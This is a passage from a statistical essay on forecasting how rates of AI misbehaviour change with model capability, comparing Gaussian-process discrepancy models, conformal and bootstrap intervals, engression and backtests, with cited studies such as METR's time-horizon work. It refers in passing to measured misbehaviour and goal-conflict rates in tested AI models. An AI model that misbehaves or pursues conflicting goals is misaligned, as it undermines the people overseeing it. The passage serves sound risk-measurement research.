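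Suppose the trend in the example wanders around its best-fitting line by 0.1 log-odds within the observed range, half as much as the noise. It would then stray by about 1.2 log-odds at x = 14. Even if the developer knew the height and slope at x = 7 exactly, a 95% interval centred on 15% would run from about 2% to 64%. Yet the wandering would raise the residual standard deviation by only about 15%, while chance alone typically moves that estimate by nearly 30% with eight AI models.

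The squared-exponential kernel has the same weakness. Changing ℓ from 3 to 6 raises the correlation at distance 7 from 0.07 to 0.51. The data cover seven doublings, which is little more than two length scales if ℓ is 3. They therefore contain only two or three nearly independent stretches of curve from which to estimate how much the trend tends to vary.

In *On the Identification of Model Error through Observations of Time-varying Parameters*, Green, Chodora and Atamturktur simulated a spring that stiffens as it stretches, shook it gently and fitted the equation for an ordinary linear spring. The fitted equation closely predicted new data from equally gentle shaking. When they doubled the strength of the shaking, its predictions failed, and its stated uncertainty did not account for the error. They propose letting the supposedly fixed parameters vary over the data, because a parameter that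 drifts suggests that the equation is wrong.

A developer could do this with a risk trend by comparing slopes in different parts of the range. In the example, the slope is 0.35 for the first four AI models and 0.32 for the last four. These slopes show no sign of a bend, but the standard error of their difference is 0.12, so the slope could have changed by more than half its value without the test detecting it.

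### A straight line plus a discrepancy

The usual way to stop the prediction falling back to a constant is to put a trend in the mean function and let the Gaussian process describe departures from it:

y = a + bx + δ(x) + noise.

Here δ is the discrepancy term, with a prior mean of zero. Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced this approach in 2001 for computer simulations of physical systems. In their version, the simulation replaces the line, and δ is the difference between the simulation and the physical system.

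The results for the eight-model example below use a squared-exponential discrepancy with a length scale of 3 and flat priors on the line's height and slope. Treating the noise as known (0.2 log-odds) makes the intervals somewhat narrower than those from ordinary regression.

| Standard deviation of the discrepancy | Rate at x = 10 | Rate at x = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line only) | 4.9% (2.8% to 8.4%) | 15% (7.5% to 27%) |
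| 0.2 log-odds | 5.0% (2.3% to 10%) | 15% (4.9% to 39%) |
| 1 log-odds | 6.1% (0.8% to 35%) | 20% (0.3% to 95%) |

The data only partly determine which row to use. They favour a discrepancy of 0.2 over one of 1 by about 6 to 1, but favour a discrepancy of zero over one of 0.2 by only 1.3 to 1.

Most of the widening comes from uncertainty about the slope of the line, not from δ at x = 14, whose variance can never exceed its prior value. Once δ can be large, some of the observed rise in misbehaviour might be due to δ rather than the line, so the slope's standard error increases from 0.03 with no discrepancy to 0.18 with a discrepancy of 1. In the bottom row, the slope accounts for about 70% of the variance at x = 14.

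*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) explains why more data cannot resolve this. For any line, there is a discrepancy δ that makes the sum of the two match reality perfectly, so even unlimited observations would reveal only the sum, and only inside the observed range. The split between line and discrepancy, and any extrapolation, therefore depend on the priors.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tested this in 2014 on an invented machine that turns effort x into work. Without friction, it would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort. Friction lowers the work per unit of effort as effort rises, so the true output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). The analyst does not know about the friction and fits a straight line through the origin.

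If the analyst ignores the discrepancy, more data make things worse. With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the estimated slope is 0.571 with a standard error of 0.012, well below the true 0.65. At x = 6, the line then predicts 3.43, about six standard errors above the true output of 3.0. With unlimited data, the slope would settle at 0.565 and the stated uncertainty would shrink to zero, but the error would be almost the same.

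A zero-mean Gaussian-process discrepancy is a weak prior because it contains no knowledge of the friction. Adding it fixed predictions within the range of the data. At x = 1.5, they were sound and improved with more data. At x = 6, with all the data below 4, the prediction was still acceptable, but more data did not improve it, and predictions got worse at larger x. O'Hagan concludes that a weak prior gives wide intervals when extrapolating, but that these may still not be wide enough. The estimated slope also still missed 0.65, though with a more realistic margin of error.

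Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then used an informative prior, under which the discrepancy is zero and flat at x = 0 and falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. This is roughly what an engineer who suspected friction would expect. The analysis recovered the machine's true efficiency only with realistic information like this. The benefit for extrapolation was less certain, because extrapolation also requires good knowledge of how the discrepancy behaves outside the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". Green and colleagues read the study as advising against extrapolation even when realistic priors are available.

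A developer has no such knowledge of which way a misalignment trend bends, and assuming a zero mean for δ is not a neutral substitute for it. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), inferences about parameters in the Kennedy and O'Hagan framework are generally correct only if the true discrepancy averages zero and does not depend on the inputs. If misbehaviour levels off, the discrepancy from a rising line becomes steadily more negative, which violates both conditions.

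### Five priors and one set of mirrors

A recent industrial test shows how much the treatment of the discrepancy can matter. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, studied chip-manufacturing mirrors that lose reflectance when heated. They had 100 measurements at temperatures from 250 to 500 degrees and a simplified formula for the damage. They fitted five Bayesian methods to the measurements at 400 degrees or below and used each to predict the hotter ones. Relative to the range of the fitted data, the hottest target was as far out as a point between x = 10 and x = 14 in the eight-model example.

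| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals above 400 degrees | Typical error in reflectance |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 97.5% | 0.030 |
| Discrepancy constrained to be unlike a change in the parameters | 60% | 0.023 |
| Parameters defined by the closest overall fit | 0% | 0.113 |
| Discrepancy split into two parts | 100% | 0.028 |
| Li and Xiong's own method, with a third part | 100% | 0.011 |

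All five methods used the same training data, but the share of test points inside their 90% intervals ranged from 0% to 100%. The two methods that failed had given stable, concentrated estimates of the formula's parameters, so an analyst looking only at the fit would have had no obvious warning. The test points all come from one experiment at neighbouring temperatures, and their errors are probably correlated, so the exact percentages matter less than the differences between methods.

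Li and Xiong say their method succeeds because it estimates the physical parameters more accurately. Inside the training range, a flexible discrepancy term can compensate for a wrong parameter. Beyond that range, no observations correct the discrepancy term, so the parameter has to be right for the predictions to be accurate. This explanation is plausible for diffusion in a mirror coating, but a misalignment trend has no physical parameters to estimate.

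Physicists often lack precise prior knowledge too, so *Introduction to discrepancy models* builds the kernel from qualitative judgments about where a theory applies. A developer could do the same by making the discrepancy small across the observed range and letting it grow after x = 7. The data inside the range would still determine the slope, and the interval would widen for a stated reason, though the developer would still have to judge how fast the discrepancy grows.

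### A prior learned from synthetic scaling curves

Where many past curves exist, they can supply the prior. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for scaling curves, which show how an AI model's error or loss changes with the amount of training data or the size of the network. Error and loss are measures of capability, and the study has no data on misalignment rates.

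A prior-data fitted network is a neural network trained to do Bayesian prediction. The researchers wrote a program that draws random curves from the prior, cut each curve at some point, showed the network the part before the cut and trained it to give high probability to the rest. After training on 1.6 million of these synthetic curves, the network could take the start of a real curve and output a distribution for later points in a single step. Training requires only a program that can draw samples from the prior, not a formula for its probabilities, so the prior can be more complicated than a Gaussian process.

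The program draws three kinds of curve. Some fall smoothly, following one of two formulas from earlier research on scaling. Others fall in two to four segments with breaks at random places. The rest fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent that occurs in some real networks. The researchers adjusted the parameters by hand until the synthetic curves looked like real ones.

They compared the network with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard simulation method for Bayesian fitting, applied to five fixed formulas. In the table, the log score is the average logarithm of the probability density a method assigned to the true values, so higher is better. For MCMC, each column shows the version that did best on that measure.

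| Curves | Number | Typical error: network | Typical error: best MCMC | Log score: network | Log score: best MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 2.8% | 4.2% | 3.33 | 3.02 |
| Language tasks and small GPT models | 44 | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.77 | 2.53 |
| Large collection of language models | 192 | 2.7% | 4.2% | 2.79 | 2.73 |
| Double descent | 16 | 3.4% | 4.9% | 2.57 | 1.25 |

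The advantage was largest on double descent, where the network assigned the true values nearly four times the density that the best MCMC version did. This is unsurprising because the prior contained double descent and most of the fixed formulas cannot produce it. Removing the rising segments from the prior lowered the log score on those curves from 2.57 to 2.12. The same change slightly improved the score on the language curves, which are simpler, so allowing for bends makes predictions slightly worse when the real curves have none.

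A Gaussian process with a kernel learned by a neural network did much worse. Its typical error on the image curves was about seven times as large, and it sometimes predicted negative error rates. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of encoding knowledge about scaling curves in a kernel.

The uncertainty estimates were better than most alternatives but not especially good. On a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, the network scored better than every MCMC version on three of the four groups of curves, but one MCMC version scored better on image classification. Taken at face value, the network's scores imply typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. Part of these gaps may be noise, since some curves have very few points to predict.

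How the researchers cut the synthetic curves matters more for risk estimates. Any curve that was falling at the cut had no later breaks. Lee and colleagues reasoned that unforeseen breaks are too hard to predict and that allowing for them would make the uncertainty excessive. The network therefore learned that a steady fall continues. Among their plotted examples, they point out one failure, a double-descent curve cut during its first fall, where the network did not predict the rise. This prior is reasonable for planning a training run, but it rules out the kind of break that worries a developer estimating misalignment risk.

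A developer also could not simply repeat the exercise for misbehaviour, because published misbehaviour trends are too few and too short. The researchers had hundreds of real curves to imitate and test against, many with dozens of points.

### The objection that the interval only restates the prior

Far enough from the data, a Gaussian process's prediction interval depends almost entirely on the analyst's assumptions. In the constant-mean version of the example, 99% of the prior variance remains at x = 14. A critic could fairly ask why anyone should fit the curve at all, since the developer could have written down the interval before testing any AI models.

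Every other method also depends on an assumption of this kind. Using a straight-line interval is equivalent to setting δ to zero everywhere in the discrepancy calculation, which is a stronger assumption about the trend than any other in the table. With a Gaussian process, the assumption is at least a number that other people can see, dispute and replace.

A developer could also set q by asking experts how far the true log-odds at x = 14 could plausibly lie from the extended line. If the answer is 1 log-odds either way, with 95% probability, an integrated Wiener discrepancy starting at x = 7 must have q = 0.0023. This implies a 95% margin of only 0.28 at x = 10, while a Wiener process matched to the same answer implies 0.65. The eight data points cannot distinguish the two kernels, so asking about both distances would help to choose between them.

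This defence works only if someone makes the judgment and the developer reports how the result changes with the settings. When software picks the length scale and variance that best fit eight points, the interval still depends on assumptions that nobody has defended. In the discrepancy table, the interval's upper end at x = 14 ranges from 27% to 95% across settings that a reasonable person might choose, so quoting only one row would hide most of the uncertainty.

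The smoothness assumption is harder to vary. The squared-exponential and integrated Wiener kernels both give very little probability to sudden jumps, such as the drop of 3.0 log-odds between two versions of Claude Mythos. Raising the variance enough to allow such jumps would also make the trend vary implausibly between ordinary AI models. The generation shifts in a hierarchical model handle these jumps better.

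## Why conformal and bootstrap intervals give no coverage beyond the data

Gaussian-process intervals depend on an assumption about how far and how quickly the trend can bend. Conformal prediction and the bootstrap, which refits a trend to many resampled versions of the data, seem to assume less, but both take the width of their intervals from past data. Neither can therefore account for a change in the trend that begins after the last tested AI model. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage whatever the shape of the trend and the distribution of the noise, but that guarantee does not hold after such a change.

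### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in four steps:

1. Fit a trend to half of the data.
2. For each of the m points in the other half, called the calibration points, calculate the absolute error, which is the distance between the observation and the fitted trend.
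3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up and 1 − α is the desired coverage.
4. Add this error to the prediction for the new case, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

In the eight-model example, suppose the developer fits a line to the AI models at x = 0, 2, 4 and 6 and calibrates on the other four. The line's slope is 0.29, and the calibration models all lie above it, by 0.29 to 0.37 log-odds. With four errors, the largest one sets the half-width of an 80% interval. At x = 14, the line predicts a rate of 11%, and the interval of ±0.37 log-odds runs from 8.1% to 15.6%.

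The coverage guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the joint distribution of the observations, including the one to be predicted, does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent ones. If the observations are exchangeable, the m calibration errors and the new error are too. The proof then takes three steps (assuming that no two errors are equal):

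- The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(m + 1). This is at least 1 − α, because of how k was chosen.
- If the new error is among the k smallest, at most k − 1 calibration errors are smaller than it, so it does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration error.
- The new observation is then inside the interval.

Rounding k up raises the coverage above 1 − α by less than 1/(m + 1). The proof does not require the fitted trend to be accurate. An inaccurate trend produces large calibration errors and therefore a wide interval, which still has the right coverage.

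### Nineteen calibration points for a 95% interval

The k-th smallest error exists only if k is at most m. For 95% coverage, 0.95(m + 1) cannot exceed m, so m must be at least 19. With fewer calibration points, only an infinite interval guarantees 95% coverage. A finite interval can guarantee at most 8/9, or 89%, coverage with eight calibration points, and at most 80% with the four in the split example. With an even split, a developer would need at least 38 tested AI models to get a finite 95% interval.

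Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes how the analyst adds each possible value for the new observation to the data in turn, refits the trend to all the points, and keeps the value unless its error ranks too high among the others. This uses all eight AI models for both fitting and calibration, but the limit is still 89%.

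These are the intervals that several versions give for the example:

| Method | Nominal coverage | x = 10 | x = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 80% | 3.3% to 7.2% | 9.2% to 23% |
| Split conformal, plain errors | 80% | 2.7% to 5.5% | 8.1% to 15.6% |
| Split conformal, scaled errors | 80% | 2.1% to 6.8% | 5.2% to 23% |
| Full conformal | 89% | 2.7% to 12% | 0% to 83% |

The plain split interval has a half-width of 0.37 log-odds at any distance, including x = 3 and x = 100. The method in the third row divides each error by the factor √(1 + h₀) from the regression formula before ranking the errors, then multiplies the result by the new point's factor, so the interval widens with distance.

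The full conformal interval widens for a different reason. A distant point pulls the fitted straight line strongly towards itself, so even an extreme candidate value has a fairly small error. At x = 14, the pull is so strong that the method cannot exclude any rate as too low, and beyond x = 14 the interval has no finite limit in either direction. In both cases, the widening comes from fitting a straight line. The conformal guarantee does not hold at x = 14, because the exchangeability assumption fails there.

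### Why the next AI model is not exchangeable

If a developer's AI models were exchangeable, they would be equally likely to come out in any order of capability, and the chance of eight models coming out in rising order would be 1 in 40,320. Developers deliberately release more capable models over time, so the next one is almost certain to be near the top of the range of earlier models' capabilities or above it.

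The guarantee requires only that the errors be exchangeable, and they could in principle have the same distribution at every capability level. In practice, an error in the estimated slope shifts the prediction more at x = 14 than at any of the calibration points. So even if the true trend were exactly straight and the noise constant, an 80% split interval built this way would contain the new observation at x = 14 less than half the time. If the rate levelled off near 2%, as in the flat trend considered earlier, the true value would be far below the interval's lower end of 8.1%.

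Coverage can fall even when new cases stay inside the range of the old data. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They built 90% split conformal intervals from half of the data and checked them on the rest, over 5,000 random splits. Average coverage was 90.2%. When they resampled the test data so that some values of two predictors became more common, coverage fell to 82.2%. Every test point still came from the original data, and the relationship between the predictors and the noise had not changed, but more of the points were in regions where errors were larger.

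### Two worlds with the same data

Methods other than conformal prediction can fail in the same way. Suppose the eight-model example could have come from a world where the line continues to 15% at x = 14 or one where the rate goes flat near 2% after x = 7. The tested AI models behave identically in both worlds, so any method that uses only their results gives the same intervals in both. If the method has 95% coverage in each world, its interval at x = 14 must include 15% at least 95% of the time and 2% at least 95% of the time, so it must include both at least 90% of the time.

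For every rate between 0 and 100%, some curve matches the trend up to x = 7 and then reaches that rate at x = 14. A method that is valid for all these curves must include each possible rate with probability at least 95%, so its interval covers at least 95% of the scale on average. An analyst with no data could do equally well by answering "0 to 100%" 19 times out of 20 and giving an empty interval the other time. On the log-odds scale, which is unbounded, the average width is infinite.

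Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) state the problem formally in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*. The data determine the distribution of outcomes only on the support, the set of predictor values that the sampling process can produce, so any inference outside the support needs an extra assumption. For example, Dong and Ma (2023) showed that two small neural networks can agree perfectly on one set of inputs and differ starkly on a wider set.

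A related impossibility result applies even inside the observed range. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that if a method guarantees coverage at each individual value of a continuous predictor, for every possible distribution, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value. No tested AI model has a capability of exactly 4.3 doublings, so the rate could be different at that point without affecting the data. Inside the range, a mild assumption such as smoothness rules this out. Smoothness helps much less at x = 14, because a smooth curve can reach any rate by then.

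In 2021, Barber and three co-authors studied a weaker requirement, that coverage be right on average within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. They showed that no method can do much better than an ordinary conformal interval with its error rate cut from α to αδ. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, that means a 99.5% interval, which needs 199 calibration points. Even this would not help the developer, because AI models beyond the observed range make up none of the cases that the old data represent and so do not belong to any group the guarantee covers.

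### Reweighting the calibration errors

If the new cases have a different mix of predictor values from the old ones, the analyst can give more weight to calibration errors from old cases that resemble the new ones. In weighted conformal prediction, Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration point by w(x), the density of new cases at x divided by the density of old cases there. The interval then uses a weighted quantile of the errors. In the wing-section experiment, this raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because a few heavily weighted points largely determined the quantile. The researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift themselves. They suggest that an analyst who doesn't know the weights could estimate them from a large sample of new predictor values, but no such sample exists for future AI models.

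The method also counts the new point itself, as if it had an infinite error, with a share of the total weight equal to

w(x₀) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₘ) + w(x₀)).

If this share exceeds α, the interval becomes the whole line. For a 95% interval from 100 calibration points with an average weight of 1, this happens once w(x₀) exceeds about 5.3. As x₀ approaches the edge of the old data, the density of old cases falls towards zero and w(x₀) grows without limit. Beyond the edge, w(x₀) has no finite value, and the theorem excludes that case. Reweighting can therefore correct for a changed mix of familiar AI models, but it provides no information about a model at x = 10.

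Barber and co-authors took another approach in 2023 and calculated how much coverage an interval can lose when the data are not exchangeable. The analyst chooses fixed weights in advance, for example favouring recent AI models. The coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ vᵢdᵢ,

where vᵢ is calibration point i's share of the total weight. The distance dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the data changes if point i and the new point swap places. The bound is useful for gradual drift, where the distances for recent points are small.

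For an AI model at x = 14, every dᵢ is 1, because none of the tested models could have been at x = 14. The interval is finite only if the shares vᵢ add up to at least 1 − α, so the guaranteed coverage is zero or less whatever weights the analyst chooses. A sharper version of the bound, which compares the distributions of the errors instead of the full data points, could guarantee positive coverage, but only if the analyst already knew how large the errors are at x = 14.

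### Bounds on the slope

An analyst can get a guarantee outside the range of the data by assuming something about how the curve continues, as with a Gaussian-process prior. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the curve is no more extreme outside the support than inside it. In the simplest version, the slope outside stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside. Those two slopes and the curve's value at the edge of the data then bound the curve above and below at any distance. For a prediction interval, they apply the same idea to the lower and upper quantiles of the outcome instead of its average.

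If the true slope in the example varied between 0.2 and 0.4 log-odds per doubling for x between 0 and 7, and stayed in that range beyond 7, the trend would go from the fitted value at x = 7 to between 7.8% and 25% at x = 14. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the gap between such bounds by the standard deviation of the noise and advise caution when the result exceeds 1, and in this example it is about 7.

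The assumption rules out the change that worries the developer most, which is a straight trend going flat. If the trend is perfectly straight up to x = 7, the smallest and largest slopes are equal, so the bounds coincide and add no uncertainty about the trend at x = 14.

Slopes are also hard to estimate. In the example, the raw differences between neighbouring AI models are mostly noise. They range from −0.1 to 0.7 and would give bounds of 1% and 74%. Pfister and Bühlmann smooth out such noise, but their simulations used 100 to 1,600 data points.

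They tested the method on two real data sets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown and the age of abalone from their size and weight. They also built 80% intervals with four standard methods, two of them conformal. When they divided the data into eight random parts and predicted each part from the other seven, coverage was close to 80%. When they sorted the data by crown area or shell length before dividing them, coverage for all four standard methods fell below 80% on some parts, while coverage for the intervals with slope bounds stayed at 80% or somewhat above.

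This supports the slope assumption for trees and shellfish, but the test was easier than the developer's problem. Only the first and last of the eight sorted parts lie beyond all the other data, and predicting the six between them is interpolation. Pfister and Bühlmann also acknowledge that any guarantee for extrapolation must rely on conditions that nobody can check.

### Engression and noise in the predictor

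*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) makes a different assumption about where the noise enters. Most regression methods assume y = g(x) + noise, so every observation describes the curve g at a tested value of x. Engression assumes y = g(x + noise). An AI model with a measured capability of 7 might then behave as if its capability were 8, and its result would give information about g at 8 even if no tested model measured above 7. To use this information, the method trains a neural network to reproduce the full distribution of outcomes at each x, not only the average.

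If g always rises or always falls, engression can recover the curve beyond the data for a distance roughly equal to the largest noise values, so more noise extends its range. In simulations with data up to x = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of about 1, it recovered the median curve almost perfectly up to about x = 4 and then began to drift. If the noise instead enters after g is applied and has a constant size, engression extends the curve as a straight line.

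In the eight-model example, the noise of 0.195 log-odds equals 0.64 doublings at the fitted slope. Twice that is 1.3 doublings, so even with unlimited data, engression could recover the curve only up to about x = 8.3. Part of the noise is also chance variation in how many test runs go wrong. This variation affects the measured rate after the curve has determined the underlying rate, so it provides no information about more capable AI models.

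Shen and Meinshausen ran a stricter test than the tree and abalone one. They cut real data sets at a point on the predictor's scale, fitted to one side and predicted the other, so that all the test data lay outside the training range. They did this for 590 combinations of data and cut-off. The table shows how often each method's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method:

| Method | Share of cases more than 30% worse than the best |
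|---|---|
| Engression | 12% |
| Neural network trained on absolute error | 22% |
| Ordinary linear regression | 34% |
| Neural network trained on squared error | 41% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% |

The figures for the neural methods use settings chosen by cross-validation. When Shen and Meinshausen averaged over all settings instead, both ordinary networks did worse than linear regression. They suggest that linear regression does fairly well because real relationships outside the training range are often close to linear. This mildly supports using a straight-line trend as a default, though none of these data sets concern AI.

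In tests of 95% prediction intervals on three data sets, engression and most of the other methods covered about 95% of the points inside the training range. Outside that range, only engression kept good coverage, while linear regression, linear quantile regression and quantile forests covered far fewer points. In one data set, the relationship between radiation and global temperature was curved in the training data and straight beyond them. The linear methods fitted a line to the curved part and extended it in the wrong direction, so their intervals missed most of the points outside the training range. Three data sets are too few to show how often engression's assumption holds, and its intervals leave out the uncertainty from fitting to a limited sample.

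### What the bootstrap varies

The bootstrap estimates how much a fitted trend would change with a different sample. The analyst draws a new data set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some points appear several times and others not at all. They refit the trend, record its prediction, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the predictions form the interval. A variant keeps every capability value and resamples the gaps between the points and the fitted trend.

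For the eight-model example, this variant gives an interval of about 9% to 23% at x = 14, compared with 6.5% to 30.5% for the ordinary prediction interval. The bootstrap interval is narrower partly because it describes the trend line and leaves out the new AI model's own noise, but the small sample accounts for more of the difference. With eight points, the resampled gaps understate the noise, and the method ignores uncertainty about the noise's true size. An analyst can correct both problems by adding a random error to each prediction and adjusting for the small sample.

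No correction of this kind accounts for uncertainty about the trend's shape. Every refit is a straight line, so even a million resamples would never produce the trend that goes flat after x = 7. Fitting quadratics instead would give a much wider interval but would still allow only one type of curve. The bootstrap measures how precisely the data determine a curve of a type the analyst has already chosen.

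The problem is worse with predictors built from decision trees, such as random forests. A tree divides the capability axis into segments and predicts the average outcome in each. For an AI model beyond the last segment, it predicts that segment's average, no matter how far beyond the model is.

If the developer fits a tree with one AI model in each segment, the tree's prediction at x = 14 is the rate of the most capable AI model in the resample. That is the eighth model in 66% of resamples, the seventh in 24% and the sixth in 8%. The 95% bootstrap interval is 1.2% to 2.2% at x = 10, x = 14 and x = 100.

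This is the narrowest interval that any method in this section gives at x = 14, and it can never include a rate higher than those already observed. It would be roughly right if misbehaviour levelled off, but it is narrow because of how trees extrapolate, so its narrowness is no evidence of a plateau. Neural networks that fit the data equally well, by contrast, often diverge beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen note that the spread among several networks can be a rough warning of uncertainty. But how quickly the networks diverge depends on their design and training, so the spread doesn't guarantee coverage either.

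### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

METR uses the bootstrap for both its time horizons and their trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual attempts at each task. The researchers refitted the time horizons and the trend for each of 10,000 resamples. The time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

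The levels matter because attempts at the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, an AI model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. A bootstrap that resampled only attempts would treat much of this repetition as new evidence, so its intervals would be too narrow.

The interval therefore captures uncertainty about which tasks happened to be in the test suite. METR regards this as the main source of error in individual time horizons. A developer could measure the same kind of uncertainty for misbehaviour by resampling test environments and then the individual runs within them. In the propensity study, this would have shown how strongly the apparent trend in goal conflict depended on the one environment about buying computer chips.

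Several other kinds of uncertainty stay outside METR's interval:

- **Task lengths.** The bootstrap treats the recorded human times as exact. METR cannot rule out that correcting for noise in them would lower the 50% time horizons of the strongest AI models by as much as 60%.
- **The success curve.** Each refit uses the same type of curve. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve moved some time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes outside METR's 95% intervals.
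- **The choice of AI models.** The main interval keeps the same AI models in every resample, so it leaves out uncertainty about which ones developers happened to release.
- **The shape of the trend.** Every refit assumes a constant doubling time. For AI models from 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days, which is outside the interval for the whole period.

A prediction interval can leave out the uncertainty that matters most for extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues projected when AI models would reach a one-month time horizon (167 hours of work). They varied the tasks, attempts, AI models, human times and statistical settings, and obtained an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They note that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

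Moss's quadratic trend, for example, reaches one month in November 2027, before that interval begins. Moss also used newer data, so the quadratic shape does not explain the whole difference.

For the misbehaviour rate at x = 14, a bootstrap likewise accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tests and AI models. Allowing for a bend in the trend after x = 7 requires something else, such as putting weight on other trend shapes or adding a discrepancy term.

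## Checking intervals against later AI models

Only results from more capable AI models can show whether an interval allowed enough for a bend in the trend. An analyst can approximate this check by running a backtest on past data. This means fitting the trend to the earliest AI models, predicting results for the later ones, and counting how many measured results fall inside their intervals. The analyst then adds the next model to the fit and repeats the process.

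A straight line needs at least three points to give an interval, so in the eight-model example the first fit uses x = 0 to 2 and predicts the other five AI models. Each later fit adds one model, and the last uses x = 0 to 6 and predicts one. That makes 15 predictions, and the line's 95% interval contains the result in all of them. But five of the predictions come from the three-point fit, whose intervals are so wide (the 95% multiplier is 12.7) that a miss was very unlikely. Only three of the 15 are exactly three doublings ahead, the distance from the last tested AI model to x = 10, and none is seven ahead, the distance to x = 14.

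Ordinary cross-validation holds out AI models at random, so it mostly tests interpolation. If the analyst holds out three of the eight, the chance that they are the three most capable is 1 in 56. Leaving out one model at a time isn't much better, because only the first and last lie outside the range of the others, each by a single doubling. Nguyen and Fithian's held-out test uses new tasks for known AI models, and their statistical models don't use release dates.

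### A score for width and misses

Counting hits is not enough, because an interval from 0 to 100% never misses. The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, penalises width too. For an interval from l to u with stated coverage 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval),

and lower is better. At 95% coverage, missing by 1 log-odds costs as much as 40 log-odds of extra width.

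The factor 2/α gives the analyst a reason to report honestly. Raising the upper end by a small amount ε always adds ε to the penalty, but reduces it by 2ε/α whenever the result lies above the interval. These changes cancel on average when the chance of a result above the upper end is α/2, or 2.5% for a 95% interval. The same holds at the lower end, so an analyst who reports the true 2.5% and 97.5% points gets the best score on average.

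These are the 95% intervals in log-odds for fits to x = 0 to 4:

| Capability x | Measured | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.3 | −4.5 ± 1.0 | −4.7 ± 2.6 |
| 6 | −4.4 | −4.2 ± 1.2 | −4.6 ± 4.5 |
| 7 | −3.8 | −3.9 ± 1.3 | −4.6 ± 7.0 |

The intervals from the line and the quadratic both contain all three observed rates, so coverage does not separate them. The line has the better average interval score, 2.3 against 9.4, but only because its intervals are narrower. If the rate at x = 7 had been about 11% instead of 2.2%, the line would have missed by 0.53 log-odds, and that one miss would have cancelled its advantage. A point forecast from the line, with no interval, would score 6.7 and also beat the quadratic. Overconfident forecasts score better over a short stretch where the trend happens to stay straight, as it did here.

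The interval score works as intended when there is more data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared forecasting methods on simulated time series. When a series contained a sudden break, the classical methods' 80% intervals covered 97% to 99.9% of later values, because the break had inflated their estimates of the noise. Google's TimesFM-3, a neural network trained for forecasting, covered 83% to 89% with intervals about half as wide, and it had the best interval score at every series length. But a method with good average coverage can still have poor coverage in some scenarios. Averaged over all the simulated processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 80% to 83% of later values at every length, while coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%.

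### Ten hits out of ten

If a developer checks ten independent 95% intervals, all ten will contain the result 60% of the time if the true coverage is 95%, and 11% of the time if it is only 80%. Ten hits therefore favour 95% over 80% by 5.6 to 1, which is useful but not conclusive evidence. Nine hits and one miss barely distinguish the two, since that outcome has a probability of 32% at 95% coverage and 27% at 80%. Rejecting 80% coverage at the usual 5% level takes 14 hits in a row, and rejecting 90% takes 29. The three hits in the example would occur about half the time at 80% coverage.

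Even these figures are optimistic, because successive releases are not independent. The three predictions in the example share one fitted line, so if its slope is too low, all three are likely to be too low. The errors at any two of the three points have a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, even with fully independent noise. Shared training methods increase this correlation, so ten releases built on one new technique may provide little more evidence than a single test.

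An interval's success three doublings from the data is also weak evidence that intervals will hold at seven. Suppose the trend starts to curve steadily at x = 7 and is 0.3 log-odds away from the extended line by x = 10. The interval there has a half-width of 0.70, so the AI model would probably fall inside it. By x = 14 the same curve is 1.6 log-odds away from the line, well beyond the interval's half-width of 0.92.

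Coverage therefore needs to be reported separately for each distance. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) does this for forecasts of national birth rates. In countries with moderately low fertility, coverage of an established method's 80% intervals fell at longer horizons, to about 63% in years 11 to 15. The intervals were narrower than those from two rival methods but had worse interval scores.

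### A backtest on 38 AI models

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a moving cut-off to backtest six methods of predicting benchmark scores from release date or training compute. They divided 38 AI models into four groups by release date. For six benchmarks, they fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

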